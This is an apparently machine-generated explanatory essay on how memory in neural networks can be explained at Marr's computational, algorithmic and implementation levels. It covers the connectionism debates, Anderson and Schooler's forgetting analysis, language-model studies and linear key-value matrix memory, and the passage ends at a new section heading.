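# Explaining Memory in Neural Networks: What Is Computed and How It Is Implemented

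## What are the levels of explanation, and what counts as memory in a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces suitable outputs for its inputs. Some trained networks can return an item when given a related cue. For example, a language model (a network trained to continue text) will normally continue "The capital of Peru is" with "Lima", and most people would call that memory.

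An explanation of this memory can describe its function or its mechanism. The function is which cues lead to which answers, and why those pairings serve the task. The mechanism is the parts inside the network and the steps by which they produce the answer. Both are easy to describe for a filing cabinet, where each file has a visible, labelled place. But training a neural network stores many items in the same weights, so a researcher may learn very little about the mechanism from a correct account of the function.

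### Marr's three levels

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the computational neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the input and output are represented and the procedure that turns the input into the output. The implementation level covers how these representations and this procedure are physically realised.

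Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It computes addition, whose properties are the same whether the numbers are written in binary or in Roman numerals. Marr explained why the register adds rather than multiplies by pointing to rules that shoppers take for granted. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the bill, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. He took these rules to define addition. Strictly, they don't define it uniquely, since the cube root of a³ + b³ also satisfies all four, but the form of the argument still holds. At the algorithmic level, a register might use decimal digits and carry from right to left. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm, though the physical implementation is very different. Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely".

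Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) complain in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that most commentators kept the "what" and dropped the "why". They discuss a brain circuit that receives signals for the eye's velocity and outputs signals for its position. The circuit computes integration rather than, say, factorisation because a change in the eye's position is the integral of its velocity over time, so the circuit's arithmetic mirrors a relation that holds in the eye itself. They also warn against reading Marr's levels as sizes. Marr's levels are kinds of question that one can ask about the same object, whereas units, layers and networks are levels of organisation, with smaller parts making up larger wholes.

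The top level is unusually easy to start on for a language model, because people chose the training objective. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts from that objective, which is to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. This implies that a model should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency shouldn't matter. GPT-4, a model from 2023, fits this prediction. When experimenters asked it to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. Looking things up is not part of the objective, though recall helps prediction in some texts. A researcher who describes part of the model's behaviour as "given a country, return its capital" is adding an interpretation and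 has to defend it.

### Mechanistic explanation

In the philosophy of science, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) applies this definition to neural networks. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts, describes what each one does, and shows how their organisation produces the phenomenon. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that such an explanation is useful in practice because it shows people where they could intervene. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes two parts of building one: decomposition, which breaks a system into parts and operations, and localisation, which assigns the operations to the parts.

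Bechtel and Shagrir fit mechanistic explanation to Marr's scheme by assigning parts and operations to the implementation level and organisation to the algorithmic level. Their example is a pair of components that inhibit each other. Over a broad range of settings, this arrangement acts as a switch that turns on at a high input and stays on until the input falls much lower. Biologists often find it in the gene networks of cells. A diagram of the loop can explain the switching without specifying what the two components are. A mechanistic explanation therefore covers both of Marr's lower levels, and a study can succeed at one while failing at the other.

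Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations in trained networks. The meaning of "mechanistic" has drifted, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) counts four uses, from a strict one that requires a causal claim to a loose one that covers all of interpretability. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), researchers usually find a minimal part of the network that drives a behaviour and then attach an algorithm to it. The field therefore makes claims at both the algorithmic and implementation levels, but with unequal success. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places the field's strength at the implementation level and holds that it can identify algorithms in principle. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024)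 argues that a great many studies find a component that affects the behaviour without specifying how it operates, which creates a false sense of understanding.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with an example from grammar. At the computational level, the claim is that a model completes sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, the claim is that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb. At the implementation level, the claim is that certain neurons encode the subject's number. The claim about the neurons could be true even if the claim about the algorithm is false, because those neurons might carry the information while the choice of verb depends on something else.

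### A phone book at every level

A phone book is a function from names to numbers. Callers need it because they know names but not numbers. The phone company assigns numbers without regard to spelling, so no rule derives one from the other, and the pairs have to be stored. The function also has constraints like those on the cash register. The order in which subscribers joined doesn't affect the answers, and changing one subscriber's number leaves everyone else's the same.

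An engineer could build this as an alphabetical list with binary search. The program compares the wanted name with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. A million names take at most 20 comparisons, and two million take at most 21.

A hash table avoids the search by computing a slot number from the letters in a name. A toy rule is to add up the letters' positions in the alphabet and keep the last digit, so SMITH, which adds up to 69, goes in slot 9. If two names land in the same slot, the table stores both there with their numbers and compares the spelling during lookup.

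Or the engineer could train a neural network on the pairs. The network takes in letters encoded as numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, and outputs digits. Nobody decides in advance where Smith's number will be stored, or whether it will be stored in any one place.

| | Sorted list with binary search | Hash table | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per look-up | One more comparison each time the book doubles | Roughly constant while the table has room | Constant for a network of a given size |
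| Errors on listed names | None | None | Possible, for instance one wrong digit |
| Capacity | One more line per name | One more entry per name, and a bigger table when it fills up | A fixed number of weights; past some point new names spoil old ones |
| Changing one number | Overwrite one line | Overwrite one entry | Retrain, at some risk to other names |
| A misspelt name | The search stops at the gap where the name would stand | The rule usually leads to an unrelated slot without a match | Digits come out anyway |

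If training goes well, all three give the same answer for every listed name, but they handle misspellings differently. Suppose the book lists Smith and a caller types Smyth. Binary search stops among entries that begin with the same letters, and a program could offer those as suggestions, although a mistake in the first letter would send the search to another part of the alphabet. Under the toy rule, SMYTH adds up to 85 and leads to slot 5, so the misspelling is no more useful for finding Smith than a random word. The network receives almost the same input for Smyth as for Smith, so it may well produce Smith's number. It may also produce a number that belongs to nobody, and the error would not be apparent from the digits.

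Marr also used this kind of evidence, observing that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they run at their limits or lack information they need. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio concluded from experiments on human perception that the brain does not use their first algorithm for stereo vision, but they kept their theory of what the brain computes. In the phone book example, though, a sceptic could call the misspelling a difference in function. The original specification covered only listed names. If it also required tolerating small misspellings, the hash table would no longer compute the right function. Whether a difference counts as one of algorithm or of function therefore depends on how fully somebody has specified the function, which is one reason people dispute whether the levels are independent.

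The columns of the table also differ in kind. "Binary search" names an algorithm, while "trained network" describes what the system is made of and how it was produced, but not which steps the weights carry out. Two networks could agree on every number in the book but compute it differently. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) similarly warns that a model may solve the same task as people using different representations or a different way of searching. Researchers therefore have to discover the algorithm in a trained network. Ku and colleagues add that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so an explanation of a network may have components that span both.

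### Writing, storing, cueing and accessing

"Memory" covers several operations that can fail separately. Writing puts an item in, and storing keeps it there over time. A cue is whatever the user supplies to request the item. Access, or retrieval, takes the cue and returns the content. A printed phone book stores every subscriber's number, but a caller whose only cue is a street address can't look up the number because the entries are sorted by name.

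Ordinary computer memory is location-addressed, meaning that a program supplies the number of a cell and receives the cell's contents. A content-addressable memory takes part of the content, or something similar to it, compares this input with the keys of the stored items, and returns the best match's value. In a phone book, the names are keys and the numbers are values.

The same memory can seem to be accessed by content or by address, depending on the level at which it is described. A user gives a hash table a name and gets back a number, without needing to know about cells. Internally, the table converts the name into a cell number and reads that cell, so a slightly wrong name does not retrieve the right number. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) distinguishes four levels and places "memories accessed by address or by content" at the level of mechanisms,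 between the algorithm and the basic components. Marr's 1982 scheme has no such level. The type of memory doesn't clearly belong to any of the levels in that scheme, because it constrains the algorithm and itself depends on the hardware.

### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. The vector at "Peru" at first represents little more than the word's identity, and it gains further information from layer to layer.

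Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens. For a given position, it computes how relevant each token up to that point is and brings over a weighted mixture of their information. Several attention heads do this in parallel. The feed-forward layer, which usually follows, processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear step, and multiplies the result by another table. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

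Weights are the numbers set during training, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes for the current text, and they normally disappear afterwards. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) caution in *From Observation to Intervention* that "early" is ambiguous in this setting, because it can refer to a low layer or to a token near the start of the text.

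A phone number in a model's answer can come from several places. If it appeared in the training text, training may have stored it in the weights as parametric memory. If the user pasted it into the prompt, it is part of context memory, which the model accesses through activations without any change to its weights. A developer can also connect the model to an external store, such as a database or a set of documents, which people can edit without changing the model.

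These memories differ most in how information is written to them. Training writes to parametric memory through many small adjustments to weights that also store other items. Processing a prompt writes to context memory immediately, and the item is lost when the text drops out of the model's input. An external store keeps a record until someone revises or deletes it. Retrieval from an external store usually happens in two steps. A search program finds the record and places it in the prompt, then the model retrieves the relevant part from context.

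### Three claims about a memory

Suppose a language model gives the right number for each of hundreds of names. If the cases are numerous and varied enough to rule out luck, this behaviour is enough to support the claim that the model acts as if it retrieves the numbers. It doesn't show that the model looks them up. In an office where every extension is the room number plus 4000, a program can give the same answers as a directory by adding 4000 to the room number, without storing any extensions.

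A further claim is that some step inside the network takes a representation of the cue and retrieves the content that goes with it. Testing this claim requires evidence from inside the network, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, explain why such evidence is easy to overrate. A researcher may be able to decode an item from the activations even though nothing later in the network uses it. If removing a component changes the answer, the component matters, but it might fetch the number or only detect that the question calls for one. Later components can also partly compensate for the missing one, which distorts the size of the effect. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation that a component supposedly performs and derive predictions from it. For retrieval, that means predicting how the answer will change when either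 the cue or the stored content changes.

A separate claim is that the item has its own place in the network, a part that holds this item and no other. Each line of a printed phone book is such a place, since anyone can ink out one line and leave the rest legible. A network could contain a retrieval step and still have no such places, if the step reads from weights that many items share. Salehjahromi and colleagues describe feed-forward layers in roughly this way. The layers can show a key-value structure, but the network combines and refines their outputs, so they do not work as isolated slots, and a component may help to retrieve a memory without storing all of it. They also report that nobody has yet deleted one association from a language model without changing related knowledge. This would happen if items had no places of their own, but also if the tools used to delete them were too imprecise.

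## Can one explain a memory by what it computes and leave out how it is stored?

In 1985 two psychologists published a model of human memory that stored all its memories in one set of weights, and a third replied that how memories are stored was not a question for psychology. Their exchange is still a good introduction to the problem because the model is small enough to follow in full.

### A memory without separate records

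People who have studied examples of a category sometimes classify its prototype, the most typical member, more accurately than the examples they saw, which suggests that memory stores averages. But people also respond to details of particular examples, which suggests that memory stores the examples themselves. A memory that recorded every experience separately could produce both results, but it would need almost unlimited storage and a way to search it. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, proposed that each experience instead adds a change to the same weights.

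Their model consists of modules, groups of units in which every unit connects to every other. A unit's activation lies between −1 and +1. Each unit receives external input from outside the module and internal input from its neighbours, which contribute their activations multiplied by the weights of the connections. Once the activations settle, a learning procedure called the delta rule adjusts each weight:

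Δw = S × (e − n) × a

Here e is the external input to the receiving unit, n is the internal input from its neighbours, a is the activation of the sending unit, and S sets the size of the step. The rule raises the weights from units with positive activation when the internal input is too small, lowers them when it is too large, and changes nothing when the two inputs match. Once they match, the other units in a pattern can supply the input that a unit would otherwise receive from outside. The model therefore retrieves a memory by completing the pattern from a part of it. The trace of an experience is a set of weight changes from which the module can rebuild the pattern.

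In the simplest demonstration, McClelland and Rumelhart taught a module of eight units one pattern of pluses and minuses, then a second that matched it on four units and differed on the other four. The final weights were the sum of the weights for each pattern alone, and the module could complete either pattern. They trained a larger module, with 8 units for a name and 16 for an appearance, on fifty distorted versions each of a dog, a cat and a bagel, along with distorted versions of their names. The dog and the cat looked somewhat alike, and the bagel resembled neither. After training, each name brought back the right appearance, and each appearance the right name.

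The psychologist Donald Broadbent responded in *A question of levels* (1985). According to his opponents' reply, he granted that memory is probably distributed but considered this a matter of implementation, whereas psychology works at Marr's computational level. A memory with a separate place for each item can compute anything a distributed one can, so he thought psychological evidence was irrelevant to choosing between the two. In his view, psychologists could keep using theories such as John Morton's logogen model, in which each word has its own evidence-gathering detector, called a logogen.

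### The reply to Broadbent

In *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) pointed out that Broadbent had used two levels where Marr had three. Psychologists measure how long a task takes, which problems are hard and how performance declines under noise, and these are all questions about the algorithm. Rumelhart and McClelland placed their own model at the algorithmic level, where it competed with the logogen model.

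This correction is fair, but it is not enough to answer Broadbent. The algorithmic level can include both coarse and fine descriptions of one process, and Rumelhart and McClelland themselves conclude that it may contain many sublevels. Two models could therefore both be algorithmic and still be related much as Broadbent thought, with one giving an outline and the other the details.

Rumelhart and McClelland then addressed Broadbent's claim that the two kinds of memory are equivalent. Two sorting programs can put every list in the same order while one takes far longer than the other as the lists grow. Similarly, a distributed model and a model with separate records can make identical predictions for a set of experiments but give different accounts of what happens inside. For one to implement the other, their internal steps would have to correspond, and matching outputs don't establish that.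 This argument is sound, but matching outputs don't rule out implementation either. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that it would be hard to tell the two models apart by experiment, especially if the rival model stored both prototypes and examples. This was a serious obstacle for explaining human memory in 1985 because nobody could read the weights in a person's head, as researchers can in an artificial network.

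Some of Rumelhart and McClelland's colleagues compared the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a language that people find easy to read, and the distributed model to the assembly code that the machine runs. They saw little reason to study the assembly code when the Pascal version is shorter. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that the two versions match exactly only because a compiler produced one from the other. Somebody who writes directly in assembly code can write many programs that no compiler would ever produce from Pascal. Theorists have no such compiler, so they can't assume that an exact higher-level description exists.

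This is the strongest part of the reply, and it applies with more force to trained networks than to people, because training adjusts weights to reduce errors and never starts from a program. But an exact description in the higher-level language always exists, since anyone can write a Pascal program that simulates an assembly program one instruction at a time. That description would be no simpler than the original. Without a compiler, there is no guarantee of a description that is both exact and simpler, which is the kind an explanation needs.

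Rumelhart and McClelland's last argument was an analogy suggested by Paul Smolensky. Newtonian mechanics agrees with quantum field theory over a wide range and is much easier to use there, but it fails outside that range. They regarded logogens and prototypes as approximations of this sort. Experiments had shown that the benefit of encountering a word twice can depend on whether it is seen or heard, and even on its format. Logogen theorists had responded by adding more logogens for the same word. With a distributed model, theorists don't have to decide how many logogens a word has, because two patterns can overlap to any degree.

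Physicists can derive where Newtonian mechanics breaks down, and a theory of memory should meet the same standard. We can derive where a description of what a memory computes will fail from the interference between items that share weights. The simulation with the dog and the cat is a small example. The description "it has stored a dog, a cat and a bagel" correctly predicts the result of every test with a full name or a full appearance, but it fails for a fragment that the dog and the cat share, because the module responds with a blend of the two.

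The analogy also supports Broadbent, though. Engineers use Newtonian mechanics to explain why a bridge stays up, and nobody faults the explanation for omitting quantum fields. Similarly, the description in terms of prototypes explains the module's answers wherever it is accurate. We need the weights to explain where it stops being accurate and what the module does beyond that point.

### The case for leaving storage out

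Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended separating what is computed from how it is implemented in their 1988 attack on connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They held that thought operates on structured symbols, and that psychology could ignore the machinery that carries out these operations, which might be a neural network. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, compare this to understanding how a program behaves in Prolog, a language for logical rules, without knowing the software and hardware that run it.

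Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that conventional machines could also have the supposed attractions of networks. Networks tolerate damage because they distribute their memories, but a conventional machine could also spread the contents of its memory registers over physical space. Connectionists pointed out that neurons are so slow that a mental process lasting under a second has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this showed only that brains don't run programs the way electronic computers do.

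A telephone company can move its directory to a different kind of disk and expect every look-up to give the same answer. Fodor and Pylyshyn had this sort of independence in mind. However, symbols and the operations on them are representations and procedures, so in Marr's terms Fodor and Pylyshyn were mostly separating an algorithm from its hardware. An explanation that went further would leave out the algorithm as well.

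Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, attempted one in 1991. They wanted to know why forgetting follows the curve it does. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had published measurements of how much effort he saved when relearning lists of nonsense syllables after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler found that a power function fits his results well:

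savings (in per cent) = 47.56 / T^0.126

where T is the delay in hours. This gives about 32% after one day and 21% after 31 days. Every doubling of the delay removes about 8% of whatever savings remain. Many people had expected an exponential curve, like that of radioactive decay, in which every *hour* removes the same share. Ebbinghaus's data don't fit one.

Their explanation begins with the premise that a large memory can't keep everything equally available, so it does best to favour the items its owner is most likely to need. Let p be the probability that a person needs a particular memory now, G the gain from retrieving it and C the cost of considering it. An ideal memory considers items in descending order of p and stops when pG falls below C.

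To derive recall times, Anderson and Schooler converted the probability p of needing a memory into odds, q = p / (1 − p). They assumed that most memories have odds near zero and a few have high odds, with a distribution proportional to 1 / x^k. Word frequencies and firm sizes are distributed this way. The number of memories with odds above q is then proportional to 1 / q^(k − 1), and the search must go through all of them before it reaches a memory with odds q. If the odds of needing a memory fall as a power function of time, 1 / T^c, the time to recall it therefore grows as a power function too, T^(c(k − 1)). For k = 2, a common value, recall time grows as T^c, in inverse proportion to the odds.

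The argument then depends on whether need does decline in this way. Anderson and Schooler looked at words in the *New York Times*, speech addressed to children, and the senders of one author's email between March 1985 and December 1989. They counted each occurrence as a demand on memory, since a message from a colleague, for example, requires the recipient to recall who the colleague is. *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* reports that, across these sources, the probability of needing a memory depended on the frequency, recency and pattern of its earlier uses, and that these relationships matched those in human memory.

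Saying that a memory system "retrieves" doesn't explain its forgetting curve, because retrieval is compatible with any curve. Cowell and Huber (2020), in *Mechanisms of memory*, make a similar complaint about neuroscience, that calling a brain region "responsible for retrieval" restates the phenomenon and adds a location. Anderson and Schooler give a reason to expect a power curve rather than an exponential one. Their derivation would give an exponential curve in an environment where the odds of needing old information fell by a constant share each day. Marr argued in the same way when he traced the cash register's addition to the rules of shopping.

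The approach also had a practical appeal, because theories of mechanism had done badly. One of Anderson's own earlier models implied that the exponents for forgetting and for practice should add up to 1, and no experiment had supported this. Theorists also had to explain the spacing effect, in which two study sessions close together give better recall if the test follows soon, but sessions further apart give better recall if the test comes much later. Anderson and Schooler judged that no theory of the time could adequately explain practice, forgetting and spacing together.

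Anderson and Schooler said that their analysis implies no particular mechanism of retrieval. They described a memory that considers items one by one, but noted that a parallel process could give the same result. Their derivation does assume, however, that items with higher odds come first and that each item is delayed by those ahead of it. A trained network that spends the same time on every look-up would show no such curve in its recall times, however closely its training matched the environment. So their explanation leaves out how a memory stores its items, but still depends on how it spends its time and effort.

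### When the storage affects the answers

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) objected to people who welcomed networks as a fast and damage-resistant way to run conventional programs. Fetching an item from memory is a single operation in a conventional model, but in a network it often takes a great many small numerical operations on features finer than the concepts people use to describe the task. Smolensky placed these operations at a level between concepts and neurons, so a network model need not be a model of brain tissue.

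In Smolensky's view, networks work by satisfying many soft constraints at once. These are numerical preferences that can outweigh one another. The overall behaviour may look as if it follows a strict rule, but it will typically depart from the rule somewhere. "Memory fetch" would then be a summary of the combined effect of the small operations, accurate only when that effect resembles a fetch. Smolensky also wrote that it was far from clear whether such models had enough computational power for high-level tasks.

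Chater and Oaksford agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. Both sides accepted that hardware influences speed, reliability and the effects of damage. They disagreed about whether one can fully specify the cognitive level without mentioning the implementation.

Chater and Oaksford argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn had misunderstood why distributed storage helps memory. If a machine gives each word an arbitrary code, spreads the code over many places and then loses part of it to damage, what remains doesn't indicate any particular word. The networks Chater and Oaksford had in mind give similar items similar patterns. When damage makes the original pattern unrecoverable, what remains still resembles the patterns of related items, so the network may answer "apricot" when the right answer is another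 fruit. Spreading an arbitrary code across a disk would not produce these meaningful errors, because the code doesn't reflect what the words mean.

They also borrowed an example from Geoffrey Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, some of its weights change. Because the pattern for gorillas is similar, the same change makes the network more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too. This inference needs no hand-written rule, and explicit information about gorillas can override it.

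This example makes it harder than the damage example does to separate what a memory computes from how it is stored. A phone book's function keeps its entries independent of one another, but storing one fact in the network changes its answers to questions about others. The way the network stores its items therefore helps determine what it computes.

A defender of this separation could include generalisation in the description of the function by saying that the network returns what it has learned and, for anything else, what holds for similar things. This formally keeps the function separate from how the memory is stored, but "similar" has to mean similar in the patterns that this network has learned. The description would be incomplete until somebody examined those patterns or inferred them from a great many answers.

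The argument from speed is weaker for this purpose. Chater and Oaksford consider a procedure that adds two numbers by repeatedly subtracting one from the second and adding it to the first. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in under a second, but this procedure would need a million steps. Neurons are too slow to run it, even if the limit is 10,000 steps rather than 100. But that eliminates only an algorithm. People are still adding, so an explanation of why addition suits the task is unaffected. This kind of evidence damages Fodor and Pylyshyn's position, since they hoped to specify the algorithm without the hardware, but it does little against Anderson and Schooler, who didn't specify an algorithm.

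Brain research also shows that memory operations depend on how memories are represented. Cowell and Huber describe how twentieth-century psychologists built mathematical models of memory without asking whether a brain could run them, while neuroscientists identified the brain structures involved without specifying what they did. Some later theories combined the two approaches. One explains recall as pattern completion, in which part of a stored pattern restores the whole, much as in the 1985 model. This works reliably only if the stored patterns are sparse, meaning that each one activates few units. Otherwise the patterns overlap too much, and a partial cue can bring back the wrong memory. A theorist who describes pattern completion without considering how sparse the stored patterns are therefore can't say when recall will succeed.

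### Sketch, explanation or starting point?

The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver think that a functional account is a mechanism sketch, which is a mechanistic explanation with pieces missing. Zednik explains in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* that a sketch describes some features of the mechanism correctly but needs filling in before it becomes a full explanation. David Kaplan and Craver propose that a model explains only if its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components.

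Binary search passes Kaplan and Craver's test as a model of a program that runs it, because "the middle entry" and "the half to discard" correspond to things the program keeps track of. Need odds may not correspond to anything in the brain, since Anderson and Schooler required only that human memory behave as if it had estimated them. If no part of the brain represents these odds, their account fails the test as a model of the mechanism.

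Daniel Weiskopf objects that modellers deliberately break this rule in good models. His example is a model of object recognition with links that carry signals at infinite speed. No brain contains such links, and the modellers showed no clear intention of replacing them. Zednik replies that an idealisation may help researchers understand one factor while obscuring others, and that they will probably replace it once they want to predict exact reaction times or learning curves. This seems right for models meant to describe a mechanism, but it doesn't settle whether every explanation must describe one.

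Frances Egan holds that a computational theory can explain a system without describing its implementation, because the theory specifies the mathematical function that the system computes. Other philosophers hold that the computational level only states the phenomenon and the lower levels explain it. Bechtel and Shagrir, who survey these positions, reject both as readings of Marr. They argue that the computational level explains by connecting the function to the environment in which the system works.

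These positions look less opposed when applied to particular claims about memory. "Given a country, the model returns its capital" describes a phenomenon but doesn't seem to explain anything. Anderson and Schooler's derivation does explain something, and it is not just a sketch, because even a complete description of every synapse could show in detail how savings fall from 32% to 21% without showing why a power curve suits the world people live in.

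A better objection for mechanists is that even if memory matches the environment, newspaper statistics don't show whether natural selection or learning during a lifetime produced the match. Zednik also reports that researchers who give this type of explanation often adjust their description of the task until the ideal solution fits the data, which critics dismiss as curve fitting. Anderson and Schooler are less open to this criticism than most because they measured the environment separately, but they still had to decide that a newspaper is a fair sample of the demands on a person's memory.

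### The levels applied to language models

Training on text ties a language model's behaviour to its environment. In 2024, Thomas McCoy and co-authors used the training objective to explain a family of errors, including the difference in accuracy between counting 29 letters and counting 30. Ku and colleagues describe another test by McCoy's team, in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words.

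McCoy and co-authors derived the effect from a Bayesian analysis of text prediction. Roughly, the probability of an answer depends on how well it fits the prompt and how common it is. If a system decodes the prompt perfectly, only one answer fits, so how common it is doesn't matter. If the decoding is imperfect, several answers fit to some degree, and the common ones have an advantage. The same reasoning should apply to a memory whose cue only partly determines which item to return.

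This resembles Anderson and Schooler's explanation and has the same strength, since it predicts the direction of the errors before anyone has looked inside the network. But it doesn't predict their size, which depends on how good the model's procedure is. A model newer than GPT-4 could have the same training objective and count 29 letters without difficulty because it had learned a better way to count. Developers also train current models on other objectives after the text prediction stage, so a complete account of what the system was optimised to do has to include those too.

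Ku and colleagues use the gap between ideal and actual behaviour to identify where a lower-level explanation is needed. They also give evidence that behaviour can reveal something about representations. Models that process both images and text easily find an object with a distinctive feature, such as a unique colour. When only a combination of features identifies the target, the models do worse as the number of other objects grows, and they attach one object's features to another. These errors suggest that the models process several objects at once using shared features. Rumelhart and McClelland had argued, against Broadbent, that psychological data bear mainly on the algorithm, and these findings are an example from a different kind of system.

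The levels are less clearly separated in neural networks. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls them a leaky abstraction, meaning a simplification that doesn't fully hide the details beneath it. She argues that where to draw the line between levels is usually a choice that a researcher has to defend. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, had already described the three-way division as promising but misleading.

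The literature on language models supports her view. Ku and colleagues list artificial neurons and circuits, which are groups of components that perform a task together, under implementation. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a 2026 preprint by Kelly, lists the transformer architecture and its hardware under implementation but uses circuits as evidence about the algorithm. The same attention head can therefore be classed under implementation or algorithm.

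"How it is stored" can mean which weights changed when the network learned an item, or which items the network represents as similar. An explanation of a model's answers can often leave out the particular weights, because many different settings of them could make the network represent gorillas as similar to chimpanzees. But the explanation must include the similarity if the answers depend on it, as they do in the onion example.

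Kelly argues that researchers understand the training objective and the architecture but lack an adequate account of what lies between them. He says that calling a language model a pattern matcher is like calling a river gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the river's shape. He also argues that work on circuits explains particular behaviours without showing how they make up a whole system. In his view, accounts that credit models with something like reasoning describe the abilities without giving a mechanism, and do not easily explain why performance can collapse when a familiar task changes slightly.

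Kelly himself proposes that language models are systems of "representational compression", in which training preserves the statistical structure of the text but loses the links between a statement and the particular evidence behind it. On this view, a model could answer that Lima is the capital of Peru, or produce a plausible reference for the claim, without retaining any connection to a document that says so. Kelly has a point about memory, since knowing a fact is different from knowing where one learned it. But compression falls short as the missing algorithm because it describes how the weights relate to the training text. An algorithm for recall would have to specify how the network represents "Peru", what it compares that representation with, and which operation then produces "Lima".

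## If many items share the same weights, is reading one of them still retrieval?

If a memory stores all its items in a single table of weights, recall is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows how sharing the table affects each item.

### A memory in one matrix

Suppose each item is a pair of vectors, a key k and a value v. To store a pair, the memory computes the outer product vkᵀ. This is a table in which the entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v multiplied by the b-th number of k. To store several pairs, the memory adds their tables:

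W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Reading means multiplying W by a query q. Each item then contributes its value, scaled by the dot product of its key with the query. The dot product multiplies the corresponding entries of two vectors and adds up the results. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

Wq = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₙ(kₙ·q)

If every key has length 1 and the query is k₁, the answer is

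Wk₁ = v₁ + [v₂(k₂·k₁) + … + vₙ(kₙ·k₁)]

The part in brackets is interference. Each of the other items adds some of its own value, in proportion to the overlap between its key and k₁.

*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) traces this design to the correlation matrix memory that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. The writing rule is simple Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together.

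Suppose k₁ = (1, 0) is stored with v₁ = (1, 0), and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with v₂ = (0, 1). The keys overlap by 0.6, and W has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). When cued with k₁, the memory returns a blend, (1, 0.6), which is v₁ plus 60% of v₂. Anyone who knows that the answer must be v₁ or v₂ can still choose correctly, because the blend is nearer to v₁.

Interference comes from overlapping keys, and sharing weights doesn't cause it by itself. These two pairs blend even though they share no weights, since their values place one pair in the top row of the matrix and the other in the bottom row. Another matrix stores the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value (1, 1), and the key (−0.8, 0.6) with the value (1, −1). Its rows are (−0.2, 1.4) and (1.4, 0.2), and each of its four weights is a sum of contributions from both pairs. Each key still returns exactly its own value, because the keys are at right angles.

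Sharing does lose some information. Storing the key (1, 0) with the value (−0.2, 1.4) and the key (0, 1) with the value (1.4, 0.2) would produce the same four weights. The weights therefore determine the answer to every possible cue, but not which pairs were stored. Someone can delete a pair exactly by subtracting its outer product, but only with a record of that pair, because the matrix doesn't show what to subtract.

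A better writing rule can remove the interference between overlapping keys. In the example with k₁ and k₂, a matrix with the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) returns exactly v₁ and v₂, and the delta rule that McClelland and Rumelhart used would approach this matrix after enough repetitions. But no writing rule can also store an arbitrary third item exactly. The key (0, 1) equals 1.25k₂ − 0.75k₁, so the memory must return 1.25v₂ − 0.75v₁ for it, regardless of the intended value. In general, a linear memory whose keys have d numbers can return arbitrary values exactly for at most d keys.

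The rule is less strict for memories that tolerate some error. Two random keys of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√d, and the errors from unrelated items partly cancel. If the values are also unrelated and of length 1, the interference from the n − 1 other items is typically √((n − 1)/d) long. For keys of 1,000 numbers, that is about 0.09 with 10 items and 0.31 with 100.

### The same pairs read by attention

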